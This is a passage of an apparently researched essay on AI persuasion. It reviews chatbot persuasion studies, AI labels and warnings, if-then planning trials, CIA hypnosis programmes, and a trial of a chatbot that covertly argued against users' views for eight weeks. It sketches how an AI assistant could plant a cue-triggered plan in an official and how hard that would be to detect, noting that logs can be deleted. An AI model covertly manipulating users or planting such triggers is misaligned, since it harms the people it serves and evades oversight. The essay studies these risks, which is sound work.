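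The results for factual information are better evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things. In the first experiment, an AI told to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for an AI given other instructions. But signing rose by 12 percentage points with the factual instructions and 13 with the others. A developer who tests only for changes in opinion could therefore misjudge which models or prompts are best at getting people to act.

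AI can also influence what people buy. In a shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2% of people chose a sponsored product when a chatbot had instructions to promote it, compared with 26.8% when the chatbot merely listed sponsored products first and 22.4% with an ordinary search page. The researchers conclude that shoppers were largely unaware of the influence. The experiment is therefore more relevant to covert persuasion than the petitions are, but shoppers again chose immediately.

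### Plans made with a chatbot

AI can help people write better if-then plans. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026) asked 543 people to choose a personal goal, such as running a marathon or learning a programming language. One group answered two fixed questions, and the others worked with chatbots that offered different kinds of help. Step-by-step guidance improved the plans, and feedback from an AI improved them further.

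People who used the most elaborate chatbot made better plans but reported a weaker intention to act than those who had just answered the two questions. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that spelling out a goal may have shown people how much work it involved, or made it feel less like their own. The researchers did not check whether anyone later followed their plan.

*Bloom* (2025) measured behavior as well as beliefs in a four-week field study of 54 people, who used an exercise app with or without an AI coach. Those with the coach believed more strongly that exercise was good for them, but they were not clearly more active, as measured by activity trackers. With so few people, the study could have missed any effect that wasn't large.

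### An experiment on triggered responses

None of these studies tested whether a plan proposed by an AI makes people respond to a cue weeks later. An experiment could test this harmlessly by having people check invoices and paying them for each error they catch.

In the first session, an AI assistant would teach everyone the job. It would propose a plan to one group: "If an invoice is stamped 'pre-approved', then I will pass it straight away." It would tell another group that stamped invoices are usually correct, without proposing a plan, and it would not mention the stamp to a third. None of the invoices in this session would carry the stamp. Four weeks later, everyone would check a new batch without the assistant, and some of the faulty invoices would be stamped. These invented results would be evidence of a triggered response:

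| What the assistant did | Faulty invoices passed, no stamp | Faulty invoices passed, with stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Did not mention the stamp | 20% | 25% |
| Said stamped invoices are usually correct | 20% | 30% |
| Said the same and proposed the plan | 20% | 45% |

The stamp adds 5 points by itself, what people were told about it adds another 5, and the plan adds 15. The researchers would have to predict this pattern in advance. If the planners also approved more faulty invoices without a stamp, the AI would have made them generally careless, and the stamp would not be acting as a trigger.

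Passing a faulty invoice costs people money, so doing it would go against one of their goals. Just before the second session, the researchers could also tell half the planners that the plan was designed to get faulty invoices through. If those people stopped following the plan, it would be dangerous only while its purpose was hidden.

### AI labels as discounting cues

A persuader would rarely choose to add a discounting cue, but the law might require one. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are talking to an AI.

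Evidence so far suggests that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make people discount it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and showed the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points (pp) on average. The effect with the AI label differed from the effect with no label by 0.11 pp (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), even though 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it.

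Calling the AI an "expert" may have cancelled out some distrust, but a plainer label did no better at reducing persuasion in a live conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a persuasive chatbot. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. The label probably didn't help because people learned nothing new from it, since at least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to an AI.

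If a cue does not reduce a message's persuasive effect at first, that effect cannot rebound later. In the worked model of differential decay, the cue's influence would be zero, and the message's effect could only fade.

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of ideas and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, participants were worse at remembering the source of an idea if AI had been involved, especially if they had used the chatbot for only the idea or only the sentence. Forgetting that a claim came from an AI could remove an obstacle to believing it, but only if people had doubted the claim because an AI made it.

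Readers may react differently if they learn that AI was used only after reading an article. In *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), an experiment with 997 people, an AI byline at the top of an article did not significantly affect its credibility. Learning afterwards that someone had concealed the use of AI lowered the credibility of both the article and its source. Receiving the discrediting information after the message favors a sleeper effect. But readers may have objected more to the concealment than to the AI, and these preliminary results concern credibility, not whether readers agreed with the article.

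### Warnings that do reduce persuasion

Warnings about an AI's motives or loyalties work better than labels. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the side it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested warnings about political bias. Its 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and ChatGPT tried to change their minds. Beforehand, some read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added details of the political ties of OpenAI's Sam Altman and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

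In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (September 2026), Orchinik and Rand reported two experiments with 3,208 Americans. They tested a warning that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that someone can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate", and that they may present only one side of an issue. Also telling some participants which side the AI would take made no significant difference.

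| Experiment | What people learned before the chat | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | They would be talking to an AI | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The AI's aim and instructions | About half |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI systems may be biased in some way | None detected |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The AI's training data favours the other party | 23% |
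| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The same, plus Altman's political ties | 28% |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can have motives to persuade or manipulate | 48% |

The two messages that had no effect told people only that they were dealing with an AI or that AI can be biased. The others gave people a reason to suspect that this AI was, or could be, working against them.

The percentages can make the effects look bigger than they are. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the 48% reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the AI had not moved opinions far to begin with.

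A warning can also lower trust in an AI without making it less influential. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. People who saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong trusted it slightly less. But they were about as sure that they had been in the right as people who saw no warning, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. Tests of whether a warning works as a discounting cue therefore need to measure agreement with the message as well as trust in its source.

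### When people forget the warning

None of these researchers measured people again after the first session, so it isn't known what happens to opinions once people forget an AI warning. The nearest evidence is Grady and colleagues' study of false headlines, in which most of the benefit of a warning was gone after two weeks. Among people who had seen the warning before the headline, those who were surest they remembered the headline were also more likely to believe it. Grady and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they remembered the warning.

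If people forget a warning and an AI then persuades them in a new conversation, the warning has stopped protecting them, which is a good reason to repeat warnings. A sleeper effect would require the original conversation to become more influential over time without a new one.

These warnings are unlikely to cause much of a sleeper effect, because they all came before the chat, and earlier experiments found sleeper effects mainly when the cue came last. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts, people who got the stronger warning wrote more and disputed more of what ChatGPT told them, as one would expect when a warning comes first.

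The warnings also left at least half the effect in place. Suppose a chat has an effect of 12.6 points and a warning removes 6.3, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. With the worked model's invented rates of fading, the effect would rise from 6.3 to about 7.5 points after two weeks and then decline. If the warning removed only 28% of the effect, the remainder would hardly rise.

Even the rise of 1.2 points depends on influence fading slowly. In the model, nearly 60% of a message's influence remains after a month, whereas in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* only about 40% of a chat's effect remained. If the chat's influence faded that fast, the rise would nearly vanish too.

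### An experiment on the sleeper effect

A proper test would put a strong warning after the chat. The groups below extend the basic design in the previous section. The invented figures show each group's difference, in points, from people who had a neutral chat and no warning.

| Group | Same day | One month later, if there is a sleeper effect |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chat, no warning | 12 | 5 |
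| Persuasive chat, then warning | 0 | 4 |
| Warning, then persuasive chat | 6 | 2 |
| Neutral chat, then warning | 0 | 0 |

The rise from 0 to 4 among people warned after the chat would be evidence of a delayed persuasion effect if it were larger than any change among people who had a neutral chat. The evidence would be stronger if people warned before the chat showed no such rise.

The hardest part is finding a warning that cancels the chat's persuasive effect. A mild one probably won't be enough, since Hey and colleagues found that readers made little use of information about a source when it came late. The researchers could first test several versions on separate groups. One might reveal the AI's instructions, and another might also point out which of its claims were misleading. They would then use the version that brought the average effect closest to zero without making it negative.

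A weak warning would also require an experiment with far more participants. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 400 people per group would have to return for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point rise, and about 4,400 per group for a 1.2-point rise.

The follow-up shouldn't come too late, because the chat's own influence fades, which limits how far the warned group's agreement can rise. Two weeks and one month would be sensible times for the surveys, with different people each time so that answering the first can't affect answers to the second.

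At the follow-up, the researchers should ask for opinions first, then ask separately what participants remember about the chat and about the warning. They could also remind some of the warned participants of the warning just before they give their opinion. If the reminder brings back their doubt, that would point to forgetting or dissociation. If they still agree with the AI after the reminder, that would point to differential decay.

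## Field trials in everyday settings

In most of the experiments so far, researchers recruited people to read a message or talk to a chatbot, and often paid them for it. In everyday life people can hang up, scroll past or never raise the subject. A message's average effect on a population then has two parts:

average effect = share of people reached × effect on those reached

A chat that moves people by 10 points but reaches only one person in twenty has an average effect of half a point.

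### Phone calls before an election

Nickerson and Rogers (2010), in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, tested if-then plans on 287,228 registered Democrats before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary. In the three days before the vote, a commercial phone bank called some of them with a reminder to vote. Some callers also asked whether the person intended to vote. Others asked this too, and then asked when the person would go to the polls, where they would set out from and what they would do just before leaving. Nickerson and Rogers used official records to determine who voted.

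| Call | Turnout | Change compared with no call | Estimated change among people reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | | |
| Reminder | 42.8% | −0.1 pp | −0.2 pp |
| Reminder and question about intention | 43.4% | +0.5 pp | +2.0 pp |
| Reminder, question about intention and planning questions | 43.8% | +0.9 pp | +4.1 pp |

The callers reached only 23% of the people they were supposed to ask about a plan. If unanswered calls had no effect, dividing the 0.9-point overall difference by 0.23 gives an effect of about 4 points on those who answered. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 points.

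Some of that effect may have come from something other than the plan. Turnout was only 0.4 points higher with the planning questions than with the question about intention alone, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. Nickerson and Rogers acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of planning from the effect of being asked about intention.

The effect also varied by household. The planning call raised turnout by 9.1 percentage points among people reached who were the only eligible voter at home, but had no detectable effect in households with two or three eligible voters. The researchers hadn't predicted this difference, but they found a plausible explanation. People who lived with other voters were more likely to have an answer ready for the planning questions. They had probably already worked out when to vote, so the call added little.

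Simply asking people whether they will vote has a less reliable record. In an experiment during the 1984 election, the question raised turnout by 23 percentage points, but other researchers could not reproduce the effect with nearly ten times as many people.

Timing may matter too. In experiments around elections in the United States and Germany, Goldstein, Imai and colleagues (2008, *Nudging Turnout*) found that asking people whether they intended to vote on a particular day raised turnout if that day was close, but not if it was distant. In Pennsylvania, people had to remember their plans for three days at most, so the trial there provides little evidence about a response that has to wait for months.

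### Flu clinics, gyms and online courses

Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2011), in *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates*, tested a gentler prompt at an American utility company that offered free flu vaccinations at work. They sent letters to 3,272 employees who were over 50 or had a relevant health condition. Every letter gave the times and places of the clinics. Some also had a space for employees to write down the date, or the date and time, they planned to go. Nobody collected these plans, so employees had no reason to follow them just to impress someone.

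Of the employees who got the plain letter, 33.1% were vaccinated at work. The prompt for a date and time raised this by 4.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.8). The prompt for a date alone raised it by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

Milkman and colleagues' claim that vaccination rose with the specificity of the prompt rests on a comparison that is not quite fair, because they sent no date-only letters to sites with a clinic on only one day, where employees had no date to choose. The date-and-time prompt did best at those sites, raising vaccination by 7.9 to 9.5 points depending on the analysis. At sites with clinics on several days, it raised vaccination by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which was not a significant increase and not clearly better than the date-only prompt.

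The one-day result makes sense if plans mainly keep people from missing a brief opportunity. Someone who forgets a one-day clinic has lost the chance, while someone whose clinic runs all week can go another day. The researchers had not predicted this difference either, and employees at the two kinds of site may have differed in other ways.

Exercise is a harder test because people have to keep doing it. In *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions* (2018), Carrera, Royer and colleagues studied 877 gym members. Some chose the days and times they would go over the next two weeks, and the others recorded when they had exercised over the previous two. Planning did not increase attendance, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a large benefit. Most members thought planning was helpful, and they had clearly engaged with the planning task, so inattention doesn't explain the result.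 *Do Planning Prompts Increase Gym Attendance?* (2019), which reports a later trial, raises the possibility that plans work better when people have only a few chances to act.

A much larger trial by René Kizilcec and colleagues, published in 2020, covered about a quarter of a million students in 247 online courses. Earlier trials in a handful of courses had found that planning exercises helped students finish. In the larger trial, the exercises raised engagement in the first few weeks but did not raise completion rates. This effect faded even though the students had enrolled by choice.

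The findings from the gym and the online courses may be a better guide than those from the election to the case of the official who learns to approve requests containing a certain phrase, because approving requests is routine work for which the official already has habits. However, a phrase on a form is a clearer cue than "Tuesday at six", and a persuader might need the plan to work only once.

### Why plans do less outside the laboratory

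These effects are far smaller than the older average for if-then plans, *d* = 0.65. Under the bell-curve conversion used earlier, an effect of that size would raise vaccination from 33% to about 58%. Vaccination actually rose to about 37%, which corresponds to *d* = 0.11, and the effect on voters reached by phone was about the same size. Both effects are close to the average of 0.15 that remained after the strictest correction for publication bias, though that average also includes outcomes other than behaviour.

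Part of the difference arises because Milkman and colleagues counted everyone who was due to get a letter, including people who threw it away or left the space for a plan blank. If only half of them wrote a plan, and the prompt did nothing for the rest, its effect on the planners would be 8.4 points.

The measured effect also depends on how researchers record behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites a review by Presseau and colleagues of planning in health research, where effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 when people reported their own behaviour and from 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured it objectively. People who have just told a researcher what they plan to do may exaggerate how well they did it, a problem that turnout records and clinic lists avoid.

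Control groups in the field have also often had more help. The plain flu letter already told employees where and when to go, and earlier research had found that this information alone raised vaccination by 8.6 points. *Increasing influenza vaccination rates via low cost messaging interventions* (Baskin, 2018) reports a 2014 trial with more than 30,000 employees, in which adding a map of the vaccination centres to an email increased vaccinations. Incentives and reminders of the harm from going unvaccinated, which had worked in laboratories, did not. A plan can add little once people know where to go, and it can't give them a reason to go if they don't have one.

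### Doorstep conversations and campaign adverts

Some short conversations change attitudes for months. In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published a trial in which canvassers in South Florida spent about ten minutes talking with voters about prejudice against transgender people. The canvassers asked voters to recall a time when someone had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people had similar experiences. A control group had a conversation about recycling. In surveys that appeared unrelated to the visits, the first group showed less prejudice than the control group, and the difference was still there after three months.

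*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), a study of chatbots that intervene with people who post toxic comments, summarises this and later experiments by the same pair. The most important element seems to be hearing a story based on the experience of someone from the group in question. In 2020, Kalla and Broockman published three further trials with 6,869 voters. They found a small but unusually durable effect, which averaged 0.08 standard deviations and lasted at least four months.

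In the Florida trial, the researchers wrote to more than 68,000 registered voters, of whom about 1,800 completed the first survey. Only 501 came to the door and entered the comparison. A trial like this measures the effect of a conversation only on people willing to have one, who may be more open to persuasion than those who never replied.

Kalla also worked on *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), which directly compares this style of persuasion with AI. In the experiment, 5,198 people recruited online took part in a study about immigration policy. The chatbots' prompts drew heavily on training materials for canvassers. Chatbots and human persuasion both changed attitudes, and both effects were still detectable after five weeks, with no clear difference between them. However, the experiment took place in an online survey, so participants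 could not turn a canvasser away at the door as they could in a field trial.

Ordinary campaigning has a poorer record. In the 2006 race for governor of Texas, a campaign let Alan Gerber and colleagues randomise where and when its television adverts began. The adverts strongly affected voting preferences, but the effect had largely gone within a week or two. In 2018 Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments on persuasion in American general elections with nine of their own, and their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Contacting voters well before the election sometimes changed their preferences when researchers measured them straight away, but these changes faded before people voted.

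The effects of early campaign contact shrank, although early contact would be a good place to find delayed effects if they were common. Campaigns reach voters months before an election, and voters have obvious reasons to distrust them but may later forget who made a claim. This isn't a strict test of the sleeper effect, because campaign messages rarely come with a strong enough discounting cue and voters also hear from the other side in the meantime. But these conditions are normal in political persuasion, and a persuader who wanted a delayed effect would have to overcome them.

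The canvassing effects lasted longer, perhaps because voters seldom hear adverts about transgender people's everyday experiences, so there was less to reverse the change in their views. These effects still count as persistence rather than delayed persuasion, because the change was already visible in the first survey, a few days after the visit.

### Inoculation videos on social media

In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues published a test of inoculation among YouTube users who had come to watch something else. They showed American users short video adverts explaining a manipulation technique, either emotional language or the false dichotomy, which presents two options as if they were the only ones. The adverts reached about 5.4 million people, of whom roughly a million watched for at least 30 seconds.

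Within a day of showing the video, YouTube asked some viewers to identify the technique in a single example, and it asked a control group the same question. Across 22,632 answers, viewers were right about 5 percentage points more often than the control group. If half of the viewers would have been right without the video, that difference is *d* = 0.13, less than half the immediate effect of 0.30 in the largest laboratory experiment on such a video.

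A gain of this size could be worthwhile because each view costs only a few cents. But the gain is in recognising a technique, and people who can name one in a quiz may still believe or share a post that uses it. A one-day test also can't show whether the protection lasts or grows.

Some of the same researchers later ran a similar trial on Instagram in Britain, using a 19-second video about emotional manipulation. In a quiz, viewers were more than 20 points better than a control group at spotting such manipulation in a headline, and a difference was still detectable months later. The evidence for this persistence is limited because only a tiny fraction of the people who saw the video answered the quiz, and they may be the ones who paid most attention.

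The trials suggest that someone who wanted to prepare people to reject an accurate warning could use a platform to deliver an inoculation message cheaply to millions of people who never asked for it, but that most of them would stop watching.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

A chatbot that people use every day could avoid the problem of getting their attention, since they come to it with questions of their own. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether it could use that access to change their opinions gradually. The preregistered trial, posted in November, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

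- One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view of it.
- Another group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. On an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, they would be about 0.9 and 9 points, which puts the open conversation's effect in the usual range for AI persuasion experiments. People in the trial could be persuaded on this policy, but the covert chatbot mostly didn't persuade them.

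The covert effect may be zero. If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. The true effect could then range from slightly negative to about 0.12. Even the top of that range is a third of the open conversation's effect.

In this trial, eight weeks of nudging barely changed the average user's opinion. This is the most direct evidence so far on slow, unnoticed influence, and it is reassuring. A common worry is that an assistant could gradually change a user's opinion through small daily nudges, without any single conversation looking suspicious.

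Fading alone probably can't explain the result. If the chatbot nudged each user by one point a week, and each nudge faded at the rate found for open AI conversations (about 40% left after a month), 4.3 of the 8 points would remain at the end of the eighth week. Fading would therefore roughly halve the total, but the gap between covert and open persuasion was about tenfold.

A more important unknown is how often the chatbot had anything to argue about. Few people ask an assistant about economic policy while they are planning a holiday or fixing a spreadsheet. An average of 0.034 could come from a tiny effect on everyone or a substantial effect on a few:

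| Share of users with whom the policy came up | Average effect on those users that would produce 0.034 overall |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.34 |

In the bottom row, covert persuasion would be nearly as powerful as an open conversation whenever an opportunity arose. In the top row, it would be weak even with constant opportunities, perhaps because a chatbot that must stay inconspicuous can't argue forcefully or answer every objection. Both rows would give the same headline result, but they have very different implications for someone whose job requires discussing the target subject with an assistant every day.

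To test whether repeated discussion of the policy changes users' views, a trial should randomly vary how often the chatbot raises it. Comparing users who often discussed the policy with those who rarely did would not isolate this effect, because people who keep bringing up a policy probably care more about it and may hold their views more firmly. More mentions would also make the chatbot's attempts to persuade easier to detect, so the trial should measure detection too.

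The result comes from one policy and one custom chatbot. People may be hard to persuade about an economic policy if they already have a settled view of it, or easy to persuade if they have hardly thought about it. The strong effect of the open conversation suggests that many of these users could be persuaded. A more capable model might bring up the subject more subtly or try to change a related belief first. There is little evidence for either possibility yet, but a null result from one chatbot can't rule them out.

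An effect measured over eight weeks also doesn't exclude a later rise, which only a further survey could detect. There is little reason to expect one here, because users who don't notice that a chatbot is arguing with them have no reason to discount what it tells them. If researchers revealed the manipulation at the end, that would be the right kind of discounting cue, because it would come after the message. But the initial effect was only 0.034, so the cue would have almost no persuasion to suppress.

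### Reaching people outside a study

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The experience of American campaigns in 2026 is consistent with this. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that used AI to text with voters, sometimes to persuade them. In one such campaign, according to Tadepalli, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

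The AI's immediate effect in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* was 12.9 points. If everyone who replied to the campaign's texts had moved by that much, the average shift across all the voters it texted would have been 0.2 points, before any of the effect faded.

Tadepalli also points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts for the midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about persuasion, since many other things affect an election and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the adverts. The reply rate is more informative because it measures whether people reply at all, a step that paid experiments skip.

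The difficulty of reaching people protects an electorate from persuasive AI better than it protects a particular person. A campaign has to start conversations with strangers, who mostly ignore it. But an assistant that helps an official process requests already has the official's attention, and the subject comes up with every request.

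## Records of covert programmes and deployed systems

Intelligence files, developers' reports and election results can show that someone tried to influence people, or that people later acted in a certain way. They can't show that persuasion was the cause, because people weren't assigned at random and nobody knows what they would otherwise have done. If an official approves a dangerous request after months of working with an AI assistant, the cause might be the assistant or a heavy workload. But records can cover things that no ethics board would allow in an experiment.

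### The CIA's search for control

The CIA ran the best-documented large programme to produce triggered responses in people. Its director approved Project BLUEBIRD in 1950, and the agency renamed it ARTICHOKE a year later. BLUEBIRD had defensive aims, such as helping staff resist interrogation, but it also explored whether special interrogation techniques could control a person, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's hearing record, *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977). MKULTRA followed in 1953 and funded research on drugs, hypnosis and other ways to alter behaviour.

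Most of the CIA's MKULTRA programme had little to do with delayed responses. Of its 149 subprojects, 56 studied drugs or alcohol and only 8 studied hypnosis. At least six of the drug subprojects tested people without their knowledge. In 1953 Frank Olson, an army scientist, fell to his death from a hotel window days after CIA staff secretly gave him LSD.

ARTICHOKE's hypnosis experiments began with the CIA's own staff. Marks reports in *The Search for the Manchurian Candidate* (1979) that Morse Allen, the head of ARTICHOKE, took a four-day course from a stage hypnotist and then practised on CIA secretaries. The CIA's internal review *Project ARTICHOKE* (1975) estimated that security staff had run several hundred such experiments, apparently on volunteers from the agency.

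The CIA's *Hypnotic Experimentation and Research, 10 February 1954* (1954) describes a hypnotist telling a woman that she would fall back into hypnosis when he dropped a steel ball. He then told her she had finished for the evening. He dropped the ball while she was adjusting her hair at a mirror, and she slumped back into her chair. He also told another hypnotised woman to wake a sleeping colleague and, if she failed, to shoot her with a pistol. She fired the pistol, which was unloaded, and afterwards both women said they remembered nothing.

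The steel ball worked as a cue, but only within minutes and with the hypnotist in the room. The experiment had no comparison group of people pretending to be hypnotised, a control that Orne and colleagues later used to test posthypnotic suggestion. The shooting is even weaker evidence. According to Marks, Allen himself thought he had shown only that a young volunteer, who may have sensed that nobody would get hurt, would obey a legitimate authority.

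### A plan for an assassination

In January 1954 the ARTICHOKE team considered whether it could make a man attempt an assassination against his will. Unredacted (2010), a blog about declassified documents, quotes the plan. The man was a former CIA asset who had stopped cooperating and drank heavily. The team would drug his cocktail at a party, apply ARTICHOKE techniques, and induce him to attack a politician "at some later date". If the plan had worked, the attack would have been a triggered response in the strong sense.

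The team concluded that it "probably" could not be done, because the man would be unwilling and unaware, they would meet him only socially, and they would have little or no physical control over him. They still offered to try if headquarters ordered it. Someone wrote "simulated only" on the memo by hand, and UPI (1979) reported that the CIA called its mind-control plans purely hypothetical. Marks also says the operation never took place.

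Two of the team's three objections were about access. An AI assistant that someone consults every day would have far more time with them than one party allows. But more time would not remove the first objection, and the surviving files contain no evidence that the CIA ever found a reliable way to make an unwilling person act.

Choosing a cue was difficult too. CIA officers wanted couriers in the Soviet Union to forget the locations of secret mail drops if the police caught them. One MKULTRA veteran told Marks that the Russian for "You're under arrest" might work as a cue, but the police might say something else. The feeling of handcuffs might also work, but a metal watchband might trigger the forgetting at the wrong time. A persuader who can supply the cue, for instance by putting a phrase in a request, avoids much of this problem.

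The same veteran pointed out that complete control would also make a person useless when something unexpected happened. Giving them room to adapt would mean giving up some of that control.

### The verdict and the missing files

John Gittinger, a psychologist who handled MKULTRA's hypnosis research, told senators in 1977 that *The Manchurian Candidate*, a film about a hypnotised assassin, had "made something impossible look plausible". By the early 1960s he had concluded that so-called brainwashing came from isolation, long stress and interrogation. The National Security Archive (2024), which has published many of the surviving papers, quotes the CIA's inspector general as saying in 1963 that, as of 1960, the agency knew of no effective truth serum or "recruitment pill", although drugs had been of some use in interrogation.

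The psychologist Milton Kline, one of the agency's consultants, disagreed. He told Marks that a programmed assassin was possible, although not everyone could create one and nobody could do it consistently.

Former officials had an obvious motive to play down what they had attempted. Sidney Gottlieb, who ran MKULTRA, testified in 1983 that the programme had never tried to create a Manchurian Candidate. That may be true of MKULTRA, but ARTICHOKE had certainly considered creating one.

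The files cannot settle the matter, because Gottlieb and the CIA's director, Richard Helms, had most of MKULTRA's records destroyed in 1973. Seven boxes survived because someone had filed them with budget papers, and they contain mostly vouchers and accounts. The 1975 internal review found no record that the CIA had used hypnosis in the field. But the National Security Archive describes a 1952 memo in which the CIA's security office reported using drugs and hypnosis on suspected Russian double agents. The review had searched that office's files, so the lack of a record in them is poor evidence that something never happened.

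The 1952 memo is not good evidence of success either. Its claim that posthypnotic suggestion gave one of the agents total amnesia comes from officers judging their own work. A suspected double agent also had good reason to say he remembered nothing.

The largest gap in these records concerns lasting effects. In 1960 the CIA's counterintelligence staff began a programme to hypnotise unwitting people quickly, give them durable amnesia and implant lasting posthypnotic suggestions. According to Marks, the agency released nothing about field tests of the amnesia or the suggestions. The one field-test document it did release concerns a failed attempt at quick hypnosis in Mexico City in 1963. Two officers tipped a suspected double agent backwards in his chair so that a consultant could rush in and hypnotise him, but the consultant froze.

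The CIA may also have been unable to detect any delayed effect it produced. Senator Edward Kennedy told the hearing that testers in the secret drug tests could seldom reach their subjects after the first few hours. The record is therefore evidence against the agency having found a dependable method, which it wanted badly and would have had many uses for, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a few people ever responded weeks later.

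### Influence campaigns that used AI

The closest equivalent to these files today is AI developers' reports on accounts they have banned. OpenAI has published such reports since 2024. Tadepalli notes that none of the five influence operations in the first one scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But these operations used models much weaker than today's, so they provide little evidence of what a competent operator could do now.

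In 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to run more than 100 fake social media accounts, including deciding when each should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. None of their posts went viral, but the operator seemed to care more about long-term engagement. That would suit slow persuasion, although counts of likes and replies don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

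Political campaigns have used AI more openly. CBS News reports that campaigns in the 2026 midterms gave chatbots approved material and had them text voters. The chatbots could hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters cared about and sometimes try to persuade them. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used the texts as another way to make people feel heard. In the campaign mentioned earlier, fewer than one in fifty targeted voters replied.

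AI has done better where people were already seeking counterarguments. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) discusses a covert study in which researchers in Zurich used GPT-4o to post on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The AI accounts changed more minds than about 98% of users. One account posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. The results show that covert AI persuasion can work outside a laboratory, but they don't measure delayed effects, because forum users report a change of mind soon after reading a comment.

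### Does missing influence mean missing power?

Experiments suggest that AI is very persuasive. Tadepalli argues that we don't see the same influence outside them because experiments make persuasion too easy. Participants volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trustworthy source, and their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly.

Simon likewise calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the hard part. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saves roughly a quarter to a half, far less than the low cost of generating text would suggest.

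A critic could object that these records would miss delayed or hidden effects. An attitude that surfaced in January could not have affected an election the previous November. The Breakout Scale measures how far posts spread, not what readers believe months later. An official primed to respond to a cue would look normal until the cue appeared.

The reply is correct, but a voter who ignores a chatbot's texts can't acquire a dormant attitude from them. The lack of a visible effect also isn't evidence of a hidden one, since both sides expect to see nothing at first. Kalla's eight-week trial tested directly for hidden influence and found very little.

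A delayed effect on many people should also be detectable eventually. If an AI system had instilled a dormant attitude, its users' opinions would shift some time after their conversations, while the opinions of similar people who used another system or none would not. Survey organisations could look for this by following the same people over time and asking which systems they use. The comparison would be imperfect because people choose their own assistants, but a sudden shift that no news event explains would deserve investigation.

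A triggered response would show up as an unusual reaction to the same cue among people who had used the same assistant. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a phrase raised approval to 25% among unprepared officials and 40% among prepared ones. An auditor would first have to suspect the phrase, and would then need about 150 independent requests containing it for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

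If the target is one official and the cue appears once, there are no statistics to examine. The best evidence would be the log of the official's conversations, in which the assistant might have proposed the plan. That log would exist only if the provider kept it, and an attacker who ran their own model could delete it, as the CIA destroyed its files.

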